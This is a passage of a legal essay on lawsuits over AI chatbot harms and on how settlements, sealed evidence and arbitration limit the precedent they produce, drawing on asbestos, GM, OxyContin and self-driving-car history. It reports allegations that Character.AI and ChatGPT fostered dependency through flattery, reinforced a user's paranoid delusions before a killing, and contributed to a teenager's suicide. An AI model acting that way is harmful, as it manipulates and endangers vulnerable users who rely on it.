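Outsiders can learn more from the *Walters* ruling than from a refusal to dismiss. It also supports Dickinson's claim that old law can handle new technology, because a Georgia court decided a chatbot case under ordinary defamation rules. However, the facts were unusually favorable to OpenAI. If an employer believed a similar fabrication and fired someone over it, the reader would have taken the answer as fact and the victim would have a real loss, so the main remaining question would be whether OpenAI took reasonable care. The ruling suggests an answer, but it comes from one trial judge in Georgia and no other court has to follow it.

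### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, who lived in Florida, began using Character.AI soon after he turned 14 in April 2023. The app lets people talk to AI-generated characters. According to his mother, he became addicted to it and fell in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mental health declined sharply, and he died by suicide in February 2024.

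His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. Her lawyers, from the Social Media Victims Law Center (2024) and the Tech Justice Law Project, pleaded strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, among other claims. The defendants were Character Technologies, which makes the app, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Garcia included Google because the underlying technology came from there. Google had also licensed the technology back, rehired key engineers and supplied Character Technologies with cloud computing.

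On 21 May 2025, two days after the *Walters* judgment, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando let most of Garcia's suit proceed. Courts do not usually treat words and ideas as products, so she first had to decide whether an app can be a product. She ruled that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not so far as they arise from the ideas or expressions within it. *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) lists the defects Garcia alleged: the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, had no reporting mechanism, and used characters programmed with human mannerisms. Conway accepted that the conversations may have harmed the boy, but on Garcia's account they were possible only because of the defects.

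The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction nonsensical. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design choices are a company's expression. He adds that an app cannot be defective for failing to check ages if the Constitution forbids the government from requiring such checks. That last point weakened in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic sites to check ages. His first objection is harder to answer, because a chatbot's imitation of human mannerisms is a design feature made entirely of words. A missing report button is a much clearer example of a defect, but it would be harder to prove that a button would have saved anybody.

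The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit. As Goldman reads the order, they relied on users' right to receive the chatbot's words and avoided saying whose words they were. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but said she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. In Goldman's view, this is plainly wrong, because stringing words together is what speech means, and the real question is who the speaker is. Conway could have changed her mind after the parties produced evidence.

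Her ruling on Google might matter more to the industry than either of these. She allowed the claim that Google was a "component part manufacturer", like a firm that supplies a faulty part for someone else's machine. Goldman worries that any company that lets others build on its language model could then be strictly liable for what they build. The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted Character.AI, partly because Google employees had raised concerns in 2021 about users reading too much into a chatbot's words. At this stage she could not consider what either company did about those concerns afterwards.

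### The appeal that never happened

A defendant in federal court normally cannot immediately appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss the case. But a judge can permit an immediate appeal on a controlling and debatable question of law if the answer might significantly speed up the case, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech organisation FIRE. Character Technologies and Google both asked for permission, and FIRE supported them. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), two technology industry groups, also supported an immediate appeal and backed Google's request to pause the case meanwhile. FIRE warned that without an immediate appeal, the ruling might stand for years until the trial court finished the case, or indefinitely if it never did.

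Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal in July 2025. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if the appeal court reversed her, and that the appeal court would have to analyse the factual allegations as well as the law. These are standard reasons, and the rule against early appeals generally saves time. In this case it also meant that the Eleventh Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, never considered the question.

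In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle five families' cases, including Garcia's, on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence, and no court decided whether the app was defective or caused the boy's death.

The order still stands after the settlement, because a settlement does not by itself erase earlier rulings. It is published in the law reports with its reasoning, and lawyers can cite it, as Chambers did in treating it as an extension of the social media rulings to chatbots. Other courts may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it. Conway was applying Florida tort law, on which Florida's own courts have the last word, so a state judge in Miami could ignore her view of what counts as a product. She also decided only that the claims were legally possible if everything Garcia alleged was true, and she put off the question about speech.

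Even so, lawyers already disagree about what Conway decided. Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers represented Garcia, went further than she did when it summarised the order as finding that chatbot outputs are not protected speech. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written to advise companies, described the product question as still open, which understates her ruling. A later court would normally choose between such readings, and one may have the chance in a Florida federal suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked for dismissal, saying it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. The judge is free to adopt or disregard Conway's reasoning.

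### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

Most of the suits over deaths and delusions linked to ChatGPT are now in a single California proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). A Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding, or JCCP, puts similar suits from different counties before one judge. The cases remain separate, but the judge handles discovery and legal arguments for all of them together.

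Eight plaintiffs in seven suits asked for coordination in November 2025. Their lawyers argued that the cases share the same defendants and product, and that coordination would avoid inconsistent rulings in a field with a "paucity of appellate authority". They alleged that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to foster dependency, through a memory that accumulates intimate details, a humanlike manner, and heavy flattery. OpenAI supported coordination. Matthew Raine, whose teenage son died in 2025, and First County Bank opposed it; both had their own suits. In *Order Re* (2026), issued on 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted the request for twelve cases. Until a coordinating judge took over, he paused the cases and barred new arguments about the legal adequacy of the claims.

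Judge Ethan Schulman is now hearing the cases. In his latest reported ruling, from August 2026, he appointed four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, and warned them to work together without undue disagreement, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He does not appear to have ruled on liability or set a trial date. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits that it expects to be added to the proceeding, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026), published on 1 December, described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

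Coordination improves the chance of a precedent. Murphy designated California's First Appellate District to review the cases, and a published decision from that court would bind every trial court in the state. Until then, Schulman's rulings will govern only the coordinated cases.

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, after hundreds of hours of conversation with ChatGPT. The plaintiffs suing over each death allege that in those conversations the chatbot reinforced his belief that people close to him were watching him and trying to kill him. The suit over his mother's death is part of the San Francisco proceeding. Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court, in *Lyons v. OpenAI*, and OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss the case or wait for the state court.

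On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt a federal wrongful death suit against OpenAI in deference to a similar state case. Federal courts can defer in this way only in exceptional circumstances, and he found substantial doubt that the state proceedings would resolve everything. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that a claim for failure to warn depends on which risks the company knew about, and the risk that a user will hurt others may differ from the risk that he will hurt himself. Seeborg's refusal seems right on the law, but it awkwardly leaves a federal court and a state court to consider largely the same chat logs under much the same theories, and they could disagree. The order does not decide whether OpenAI is liable, although headlines saying the company failed to "duck" the claims might suggest otherwise.

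### Bellwether trials and K.G.M. v. Meta

The social media cases, which are about two years ahead, may show how a large group of coordinated suits could end. Thousands of plaintiffs allege that Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat damaged children's mental health. Trying every case would take decades, so judges use bellwether trials, in which juries decide a few representative cases and lawyers use the results to estimate what the remaining cases are worth. A bellwether verdict does not bind the other plaintiffs.

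Suppose, for example, that both sides come to expect plaintiffs to win half their trials and receive $6 million for each win. An average case is then worth $3 million before costs, and a company facing 2,000 of them has good reason to consider settling them all for nearly $6 billion. If it wins the next two trials, the estimate falls. This process estimates what the cases are worth without producing a legal rule.

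In November 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California state cases in Los Angeles, refused to end them by summary judgment and sent three to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). The first plaintiff, a young woman identified as K.G.M., sued over the apps she had used as a child. Snap and TikTok settled with her just before trial, so the jury heard the case against only Meta and YouTube. In March 2026 it found both companies liable and awarded $6 million.

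A verdict gives no reasons, so it doesn't show other companies why the defendants lost. The best evidence comes from the jurors. Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial* reports that they did not find Meta's chief executive credible, which K.G.M.'s lawyer attributed to catching him off guard. Other companies can learn very little from that about how to design their apps.

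Meta and YouTube asked Kuhl to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, and she refused in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). In August, while the second and third trials were still in preparation, the plaintiffs' lawyer asked to combine them. Meta's lawyer objected that they were "fundamentally different cases", according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*. If Meta's lawyer is right, there is also reason to doubt how much anyone can infer from one bellwether trial about thousands of other cases.

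Kuhl's written rulings are a better source of law than the verdict. When Meta argued in K.G.M.'s case that the claims were barred by Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for users' posts, she mostly referred the company to her 89-page ruling from 2023. That ruling is not binding precedent, but it has worked somewhat like precedent within her own group of cases. Schulman's rulings on ChatGPT may come to work the same way.

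### Judges who disagree

Trial judges have issued conflicting rulings on similar claims. In 2023, Kuhl threw out the product liability claims but kept the negligence claim against all the companies, as she recalled in *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike Third Party Misconduct* (2024). Conway kept both kinds of claim against Character.AI. A plaintiff in Los Angeles could therefore have to prove carelessness, while one with the same injury in Orlando could have to prove only a defect.

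Judges also disagree about speech. In *Angelilli v. Activision*, a federal judge in Illinois rejected claims that the game platform Roblox had addicted its users, partly because calling a game addictive seemed to be another way of calling it engaging. Goldman criticises Conway for not discussing that decision, which was not binding in Florida but dealt with a similar argument. A federal court in California twice dismissed a suit that bereaved parents and others had brought against TikTok and YouTube, first in February 2025, with permission to amend the complaint, and again in its *Order Granting Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint*.

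Disagreement could also develop over Section 230. In *Bouck*, a case against a social media platform, the judge let claims proceed on the theory that the platform's generative AI tools can make it a creator of unlawful content. The *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), published by Katten, a law firm that advises advertisers, notes that the decision is not binding and that the Ninth Circuit may never affirm it.

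Higher courts can resolve only some of these conflicts nationwide. Section 230 and the First Amendment are federal law, so one Supreme Court decision would settle what they mean everywhere. Whether a chatbot is a product is a question of state tort law, so no court can answer it for all fifty states.

### How much of this is precedent

Meta argued that it could appeal a judge's refusal of Section 230 immunity immediately, without waiting for the case to end. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the Ninth Circuit rejected this argument and dismissed Meta's appeals in an opinion by Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2026). The decision binds federal trial courts in California and the other western states the circuit covers. An AI company that loses a Section 230 argument in those courts will normally have to wait until the case ends to appeal. If it settles first, no appeals court will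 rule on the argument.

| Case | Legal question | Stage reached | Weight as precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Is an airline liable for its chatbot's false advice? | Decided for the customer, February 2024 | None binding; persuasive at most |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Did an invented accusation defame the man it named? | Summary judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 | Persuasive only |
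| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Is a chatbot app a product, and is its output speech? | Most claims survived dismissal, May 2025; settled, January 2026 | Persuasive only; speech question left open |
| JCCP 5431 | Is OpenAI liable for deaths and delusions linked to ChatGPT? | Before trial; lead lawyers appointed, August 2026 | None yet on liability |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | Must a federal court wait for the related state case? | Allowed to proceed, April 2026 | Persuasive, on that procedural point only |
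| *K.G.M. v. Meta* | Did the design of social media apps harm a young user? | $6 million verdict, March 2026; upheld by the trial judge, June 2026 | Verdict none; the judge's written rulings persuasive |
| *People of the State of CA v. Meta* | Can a company appeal at once when it loses on Section 230? | Appeals dismissed, August 2026 | Binding on federal courts in the Ninth Circuit |

The table leaves out self-driving-car cases, the hiring-software suit *Mobley v. Workday*, and government suits such as those that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October 2026 and California's in November. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the October suits.

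The only appellate ruling in the table is about when a social media company can appeal, and none of these cases has produced an appellate ruling on liability for AI output. An appeal court elsewhere in the common-law world may have issued one, since the San Francisco plaintiffs complained in 2025 of a shortage of appellate authority rather than a complete absence.

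## Settlements, sealed evidence and private arbitration

Few civil suits end with a court explaining who was liable and why. The law professor Marc Galanter found that 11.5 percent of civil cases in US federal courts ended during or after a trial in 1962, compared with 1.8 percent in 2002. The share has since fallen below 1 percent. The National Center for State Courts studied about 925,000 civil cases that closed in ten large urban counties in 2012 and 2013, and found that trials, summary judgments and arbitration awards together ended about 4 percent of them.

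The rest did not all settle, since some plaintiffs give up, some lose on a motion, and some defendants never respond. Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers estimated in 2009 that about two-thirds of the cases they studied in two federal districts had settled, with a higher share among tort cases. Companies choose which cases to settle, so the missing cases are not a random sample. If they were, courts would still develop the right rules, only more slowly.

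### What each kind of secrecy hides

People often say "secret settlement" when they mean one of several arrangements, which operate at different stages and hide different things.

| Arrangement | Who imposes it | What it hides | What usually stays public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential settlement | The parties, by contract | The sum paid, and often whatever the plaintiff learned | The complaint and any earlier rulings |
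| Protective order | A judge, normally because both sides ask | Documents and testimony that the parties exchange in discovery | Whatever they later file openly or use at trial |
| Sealed filing | A judge | Evidence and arguments that the parties put before the court | The fact that somebody filed something, and usually the ruling |
| Arbitration clause with class waiver | The company, in its terms of service | Nearly the whole dispute | Very little |

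Most confidential settlements don't need a judge's approval. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, searched about 289,000 civil cases and found sealed settlement agreements in less than 0.5% of them. In the other cases that settled, the parties signed a private contract and told the court the case was over.

Protective orders do more to limit what the public learns about how a company behaved. Court rules once required lawyers to file discovery material with the court, where anyone could read it. Rule changes in the 1980s and 1990s let lawyers exchange it privately, as Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) explains, and judges now routinely issue protective orders that require them to keep it confidential. Unless a case goes to trial, the public generally sees such a document only if a lawyer attaches it to a motion, which a judge can also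 seal.

Arbitration takes the dispute out of court. The customer agrees, usually by clicking through the terms of service, to let a private arbitrator decide any claim. A class waiver requires each customer to bring the claim alone. Arbitrators rarely publish their reasons, and their awards bind only the parties. Courts can overturn an award only on narrow grounds such as corruption, so appeals don't supply the missing precedent. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that states cannot refuse to enforce arbitration clauses merely because they rule out class actions. California makes arbitration providers publish the results of consumer cases, including the sums awarded, but not the reasons for the decisions.

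The main AI companies differ on whether consumers must arbitrate disputes. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's terms for American consumers required arbitration and waived class actions, with an exception for small-claims courts and a right to opt out within 30 days of opening an account. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers brought similar claims, the arbitration provider would handle them in batches. Anthropic's consumer terms and Google's general terms had no arbitration clause and sent disputes to courts in California. Character Technologies had an arbitration clause. A Texas mother told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company had forced her family into arbitration, under terms that her son supposedly accepted at 15 and that limited its liability to $100. The company denied ever offering her $100.

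Arbitration clauses are weakest in the most serious cases. Minors can usually disown a contract, and relatives who sue over a death often never agreed to the terms themselves. This probably helps explain why the suits over ChatGPT deaths are in open court. An adult who loses money because of a chatbot's mistake did agree to the terms, so unless she opted out in the first month, her claim is likely to be decided by an arbitrator.

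### Which cases a company settles

Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) explains why settlement would distort the law. It distinguishes "repeat players", such as insurance companies, which expect many similar disputes, from "one-shotters", such as a person hurt in a car accident. As in Rubin's model, only the side that expects more cases has a lasting interest in the rule, so the insurer can give up money in one case to get a better rule for later ones. Galanter therefore expected repeat players to settle cases that might produce a rule against them and to fight or appeal those likely to produce a favourable one. Over time, precedents would tilt in their favour even if every judge were fair.

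Suppose somebody sues an AI company for $10 million, and the company expects 40 more claims of the same size. It has a 50 percent chance of losing each of those, so it expects them to cost $200 million. If it loses the current case in public, its chance of losing each later claim rises to 75 percent and the expected cost to $300 million. If it wins, the chance falls to 25 percent and the cost to $100 million. A trial costs each side $1 million. The calculations below compare a case that the company will probably lose with one that it will probably win.

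| | 80% likely to lose | 20% likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damages in this case | $8m | $2m |
| Company's trial costs | $1m | $1m |
| Expected change in the cost of the other 40 claims | +$60m | −$60m |
| Most the company would pay to avoid trial | $69m | Nothing, since it expects to gain $57m from trial |
| Least the plaintiff would accept | $7m | $1m |

A trial would add an expected $60 million to the cost of the other claims against the company, because it has an 80 percent chance of losing, which would raise that cost by $100 million, and a 20 percent chance of winning, which would lower it by $100 million. That is far more than the $8 million at stake in the case itself. The plaintiff expects $8 million from a trial, minus the $1 million cost, and has no reason to care about the other 40 people. Any settlement between $7 million and $69 million suits both sides, so they will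 almost certainly settle.

In the weak case, the plaintiff would take $1 million, but the company would rather have its day in court. The dividing line under these assumptions is a 49 percent chance of losing. Now imagine ten victims, five with strong cases and five with weak ones. If all ten went to trial, the company would lose about five. Instead it settles the five strong cases, tries the five weak ones and loses about one. Anyone reading the public record would see a company that wins four times out of five, and judges looking for precedents would find mostly rulings on its best facts. (This leaves out the effect of each verdict on the next case, which would tilt the record further.)

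A company has reason to pay extra for a settlement that includes secrecy. If it paid one claimant $30 million and 40 others found out, they would raise their demands. A plaintiff with a strong case can therefore gain a lot from agreeing to secrecy.

The example assumes that only the company cares about later cases, but plaintiffs' lawyers often do too. Suppose one law firm represented all 41 plaintiffs and could treat their claims as a single pool. It would then want at least $67 million for the strong case, because that is what the case is worth to the whole group. The company would still pay up to $69 million, and the $2 million difference is what a trial would cost the two sides together. They would therefore still settle, and the firm would rather drop the weak case than let it set a bad precedent. The record of decided cases would no longer favour the company, but it would contain very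 few cases. In practice, lawyers have to put each client's interests first, so a firm cannot turn down a good offer to one family for the sake of the other forty.

Galanter qualified his argument. Few cases depend on what the rule should be, and a company's staff lawyers sometimes fight cases the company would do better to settle, because a large payment would make them look bad. He also noted that settlements can work as informal precedent where lawyers share information, as they did in car accident claims. A handful of firms and non-profits bring many of the chatbot suits, so they may already know roughly what a given injury is worth, though an engineer at a rival company does not.

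*The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"* reports that a large body of studies has confirmed that repeat players do better in court. Those studies do not prove that selective settlement is the cause, since repeat players might do better for many reasons, including greater wealth and better lawyers. In *Do the Haves Come Out Ahead in Alternative Justice Systems?*, Menkel-Meadow (1999) asked whether repeat players also do better in private procedures. Arbitration is a particular concern because the company may appear before the same provider hundreds of times and the customer only once.

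There have been too few AI cases to test Galanter's prediction, but two are consistent with it. The clearest ruling on an AI developer's liability came in *Walters*, where the reader never believed the false accusation and the plaintiff lost nothing because of it. In *Garcia*, the companies settled. Neither outcome shows what the companies' lawyers were thinking.

### The asbestos settlement of 1933

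Johns-Manville, the dominant American asbestos company, knew by the early 1930s that asbestos dust scarred workers' lungs, a disease called asbestosis. In November 1933 a committee of its board authorised the president to settle former employees' suits, including any they might bring later, according to the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Fischer v. Johns-Manville Corp* (1986). The company settled 11 cases on condition that the workers' lawyer never sue it again, according to an *FAQ* by the Center for Justice & Democracy, which campaigns for the right to sue. The history podcast *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making* puts the total settlement at $30,000, or about $2,700 a worker.

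This was a good deal for Johns-Manville and may have been the best the workers could get during the Depression. It also took the lawyer who knew most about the disease out of the field. The next month, Johns-Manville executives met executives from Raybestos-Manhattan, another large asbestos firm, and, according to the minutes, decided to continue, for the time being, "our past policy of keeping this matter confidential".

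James Fischer started work in 1938 at a New Jersey plant that used Johns-Manville's asbestos. He ground ore and bagged fibre, and nobody warned him about the dust. He fell ill in 1977. A jury awarded him and his wife $91,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages against Johns-Manville and a second supplier. In 1986, New Jersey's highest court upheld the punitive damages, 53 years after the first settlement.

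*Coping with Insidious Injuries*, Calhoun and Hiller's 1988 study of Johns-Manville, found that most early asbestos claims settled out of court and only one suit reached an appeal court before 1970. An appeal court first held in 1973 that asbestos manufacturers could be liable for failing to warn the people who used their products. Thousands of suits followed, perhaps 13,000 against Johns-Manville alone by 1982, though fewer than a hundred reached trial. In 1977 a plaintiff's lawyer found letters from the 1930s in which executives agreed to keep asbestos disease out of the trade press. Juries then became much harder on Johns-Manville, and in 1982 it filed for bankruptcy while still profitable.

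The 1933 settlement only partly explains why courts set no precedent for forty years. Asbestosis takes 10 to 30 years to develop, the industry controlled much of the research, and workers' compensation laws stopped many employees from suing their employers. Still, 11 sick men did sue in 1933, and the settlement ended their case without a ruling.

### The ignition switch

Brooke Melton, 29, died in March 2010 when the ignition switch of her 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt failed and she lost control. Her parents sued General Motors (GM). In discovery, their lawyer, Lance Cooper, found documents showing that engineers had known for years that the key could slip out of the "run" position, WTOP reported. GM had sent dealers a bulletin but told them to fix the problem only if a customer complained. Cooper's expert also noticed that later switches were different inside, although GM's lead switch designer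 testified that he had never authorised a change.

The Meltons settled for $5 million. After GM recalled the first cars in February 2014, they sued again, alleging that GM had hidden the defect and withheld evidence before the settlement, according to Insurance Journal (2015). They settled the second suit on confidential terms. By then GM had recalled 2.59 million cars, and people had blamed the switch for 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

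The case against GM supports the argument for litigation, because a private lawyer found a defect that a federal regulator had missed and helped to bring about the recall. But GM had already settled cases over these cars as early as 2005 and insisted on secrecy, according to MPR News' *GM recall* (2014), so each new family's lawyer had to investigate from scratch.

GM's own lawyers were better placed than outsiders to spot the pattern, because GM staff sat on the committees that decided which claims to settle and saw the claims side by side. The committees missed the pattern, which confidentiality made hard for anyone else to see. An internal investigation by the lawyer Anton Valukas produced a 325-page report on eleven years of missteps, including GM's lawyers failing to heed warnings from outside lawyers about punitive damages (Insurance Journal (2014) summarises it). ACC Docket, a magazine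 for company lawyers, lists failure to spot "trends" among the report's criticisms.

GM also settled selectively once the claims reached a single federal court. Less than a month before what would have been the third trial, it settled confidentially with Nadia Yingling, whose husband had died after a crash, Fortune (2016) reported. That September it settled the last two bellwether cases, and in 2017 it settled confidentially with as many as 203 more plaintiffs.

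### What Reuters found under seal

In 1991 the law professor Arthur Miller wrote that nobody had real data on whether court secrecy endangered the public. Reporters at Reuters set out to collect some, as Levine and Girion (2019) describe in their testimony to Congress, *The Federal Judiciary in the 21st Century*. The reporters used software to search 90 million court actions in 3.2 million federal civil suits from 2006 to 2016, and found that judges had let litigants seal material in at least 65 percent of product liability cases. They then spent months reading the dockets of 115 of the largest groups of such cases from the previous 20 years.

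Judges had sealed information relevant to public health or safety in 55 of the 115 groups of cases. Those 55 groups contained nearly 250,000 individual claims of death or injury. Most courts require a judge to weigh secrecy against the public's interest and explain the result, but in 85 percent of the cases with sealed safety information the judge gave no explanation. In at least 31 groups, judges sealed entire arguments about the strength of the evidence.

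The main example is the litigation over OxyContin, an opioid painkiller. West Virginia sued its maker, Purdue Pharma, in 2001, alleging that the company had misled doctors, partly by promising 12 hours of relief. In 2004 Judge Booker Stephens ruled that the evidence was strong enough for a jury, but sealed it. He later told Reuters that he had only done what the two sides requested. Purdue settled almost immediately for $10 million. At least 16 other judges sealed Purdue's documents without explanation. In 2016 the Los Angeles Times published the contents of some of the sealed documents, which showed that Purdue knew the drug often wore off early and that its sales staff answered doctors' complaints by recommending higher doses.

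This seems worse than an ordinary settlement. A judge had examined the evidence and ruled on it, so the case was formally part of the public record, but outsiders could not learn which facts had persuaded him. An AI company could likewise lose an argument over its internal safety tests without the public learning what the tests showed.

Reuters counts 245,000 opioid deaths between the 2004 settlement and the leak, while the evidence was secret. Nobody can say how many of those people would have lived if the evidence had been public. Purdue says it gave the Food and Drug Administration everything the agency required. The report is more persuasive on a narrower point, that in 2010 a federal judge refused to let a Mississippi lawyer show the agency 21 Purdue documents.

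### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars injured people several years before chatbots did, so courts have had longer to make law about them.

In December 2017 a Chevrolet Bolt belonging to GM's self-driving unit, Cruise, collided with Oscar Nilsson's motorcycle in San Francisco. Nilsson sued in January 2018, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. It was an open question whether a court could judge software by the standard of a careful driver. In its answer to the complaint, GM accepted that the car had to use reasonable care. Nilsson and GM settled within about five months for an undisclosed sum, and no judge ruled on Nilsson's theory.

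On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with her husband and daughter within two weeks. The public still knows a lot about the crash because the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not decide liability, published a report in 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Other developers could learn from these findings, which came from an agency rather than a court.

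Tesla's record on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, at first looks much like the worked example. The company won jury trials in Los Angeles and Riverside in 2023. In April 2024, just before another trial, it settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in a 2018 crash, and asked the court to keep the amount secret.

Tesla misjudged one Autopilot suit when it turned down a chance to settle for $60 million. The suit arose from an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, where a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a T-junction while its driver looked for his dropped phone. It hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. Within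 weeks it confidentially settled two more suits over fatal or serious crashes in California.

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows that companies cannot always choose which cases go to trial, and an appeal could produce a binding opinion, which the AI cases lack. The case produced written pretrial rulings and evidence in open court about what Tesla had recorded of the crash. All of this exists because settlement talks failed. A more cautious company, or one that knew its own files better, would probably have settled.

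### Fiss and his critics

The Yale law professor Owen Fiss thought American courts were wrong to encourage settlement. *Against Settlement* (Fiss, 1984) compares it to plea bargaining, in which an accused person may give up a trial under pressure. A poor plaintiff may need money at once and accept less than the claim is worth, may lack the information to value it, or may be unable to afford a trial. The defendant can also subtract the plaintiff's trial costs from any offer. In the worked example, the plaintiff would therefore accept $7 million for a claim worth $8 million. Fiss doubted that contingent fees, where the lawyer takes a share of the winnings, solve this, because the plaintiff then depends on the lawyer's willingness to invest in the case.

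Fiss's argument about the purpose of courts matters more for AI. He thought that judges are public officials whose job is to interpret and apply the law, which they can do only when somebody brings them a dispute. If courts existed only to settle quarrels, a settlement would do the same job more cheaply. But when the parties settle, he wrote, "society gets less than what appears", and it gives something up without realising it.

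Many lawyers found this too sweeping. Michael Moffitt's *Three Things To Be Against* (2010) says that many of the issues Fiss raised need more nuanced treatment, and Issacharoff and Klonoff's *The Public Value of Settlement* argues that settlements can also serve the public. The simplest objection is that the claim belongs to the victim. A mother whose son has died may not want to spend five years establishing a rule for the industry, and it is hard to see why she should have to. Fiss agreed that nobody should force her. Privacy matters too, because the evidence in chatbot cases is often the dead person's most intimate conversations, and a trial would expose them to reporters.

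Speed and certainty can also be worth more than a ruling. Weinstein, whose *Comments on Owen M. Fiss, Against Settlement* appeared in 2009, was the federal judge in the litigation over Agent Orange, a herbicide that the US military sprayed in Vietnam. The manufacturers settled with the veterans for $180 million in 1984, just before trial. About 52,000 veterans or their survivors received cash payments averaging roughly $3,800, a small sum for a ruined life. After the settlement, Weinstein dismissed the claims of veterans who had opted out, because they could not prove that the herbicide had caused their illnesses, and they received nothing.

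The critics are right that settling can be a sensible choice for a grieving family, but Fiss is right that settlements as a whole leave courts with few cases to reason about. Fiss would not force anyone to trial either, so reformers have to ask whether the public can get the information from these cases without a judgment.

### Laws against secrecy

Florida and Texas both limited secrecy in litigation in 1990. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act bars courts from concealing information about a "public hazard" and makes private agreements to conceal one unenforceable. The hazard can be a product that "has caused and is likely to cause injury", which could cover a chatbot. Journalists and other affected people can challenge the secrecy. Texas presumes that court records are open to the public. This presumption also covers some unfiled settlements and discovery material that bear on public health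 or safety, but not the amounts paid in settlements.

Opponents predicted that such rules would stop cases from settling. The federal district court in South Carolina banned sealed settlements in 2002, and Joseph Anderson, the judge who proposed the ban, later reported that cases continued to settle and that trials had not increased. This evidence is useful but limited, because the ban covered only agreements filed with the court, and most settling parties do not file theirs.

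Limits on court secrecy are hard to enforce. West Virginia's law already required Judge Stephens to weigh the public interest and give reasons in the Purdue case. He did neither and faced no consequences. A judge with a crowded docket has little reason to question secrecy that both sides want, and the people who might object do not know what is being withheld. The settlement in *Garcia*, a Florida case, still had undisclosed terms. A company can also settle before anyone sues, which leaves no docket for a reporter to search.

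In 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration advised judges to write exceptions into protective orders so that lawyers could send the agency safety records. The next year it opened an investigation into Goodyear tyres on motor homes, partly because an Arizona judge had released the company's files. Reuters' *How secrecy in U.S. courts hobbles regulators* found that only three of the 55 mass cases with sealed safety information had protective orders that specifically allowed this kind of sharing.

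Companies have fought broader laws for decades, and some of their arguments are reasonable. A Ford lawyer told Congress in 1994 that unproven allegations mislead the public, and the lobbyist Al Cortese told Reuters that company files remain private property even after the other side obtains them in a lawsuit. Trade secrets matter to AI developers, whose training methods are worth a great deal to rivals, but they are a weaker reason to hide what a company knew about injuries to its users.

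### Pooling the files of closed claims

Calhoun and Hiller concluded from the asbestos story that preventing such injuries depends less on punishment than on collecting and publishing good data. American anaesthetists had started doing this in the mid-1980s, when malpractice suits against them were common and expensive. For what became the Closed Claims Project, the American Society of Anesthesiologists persuaded insurers to open their files on closed claims, including settled ones. Anaesthetists visited the insurers, read each file and recorded details of the patient, the equipment, the error and the payment on a standard form, leaving out names.

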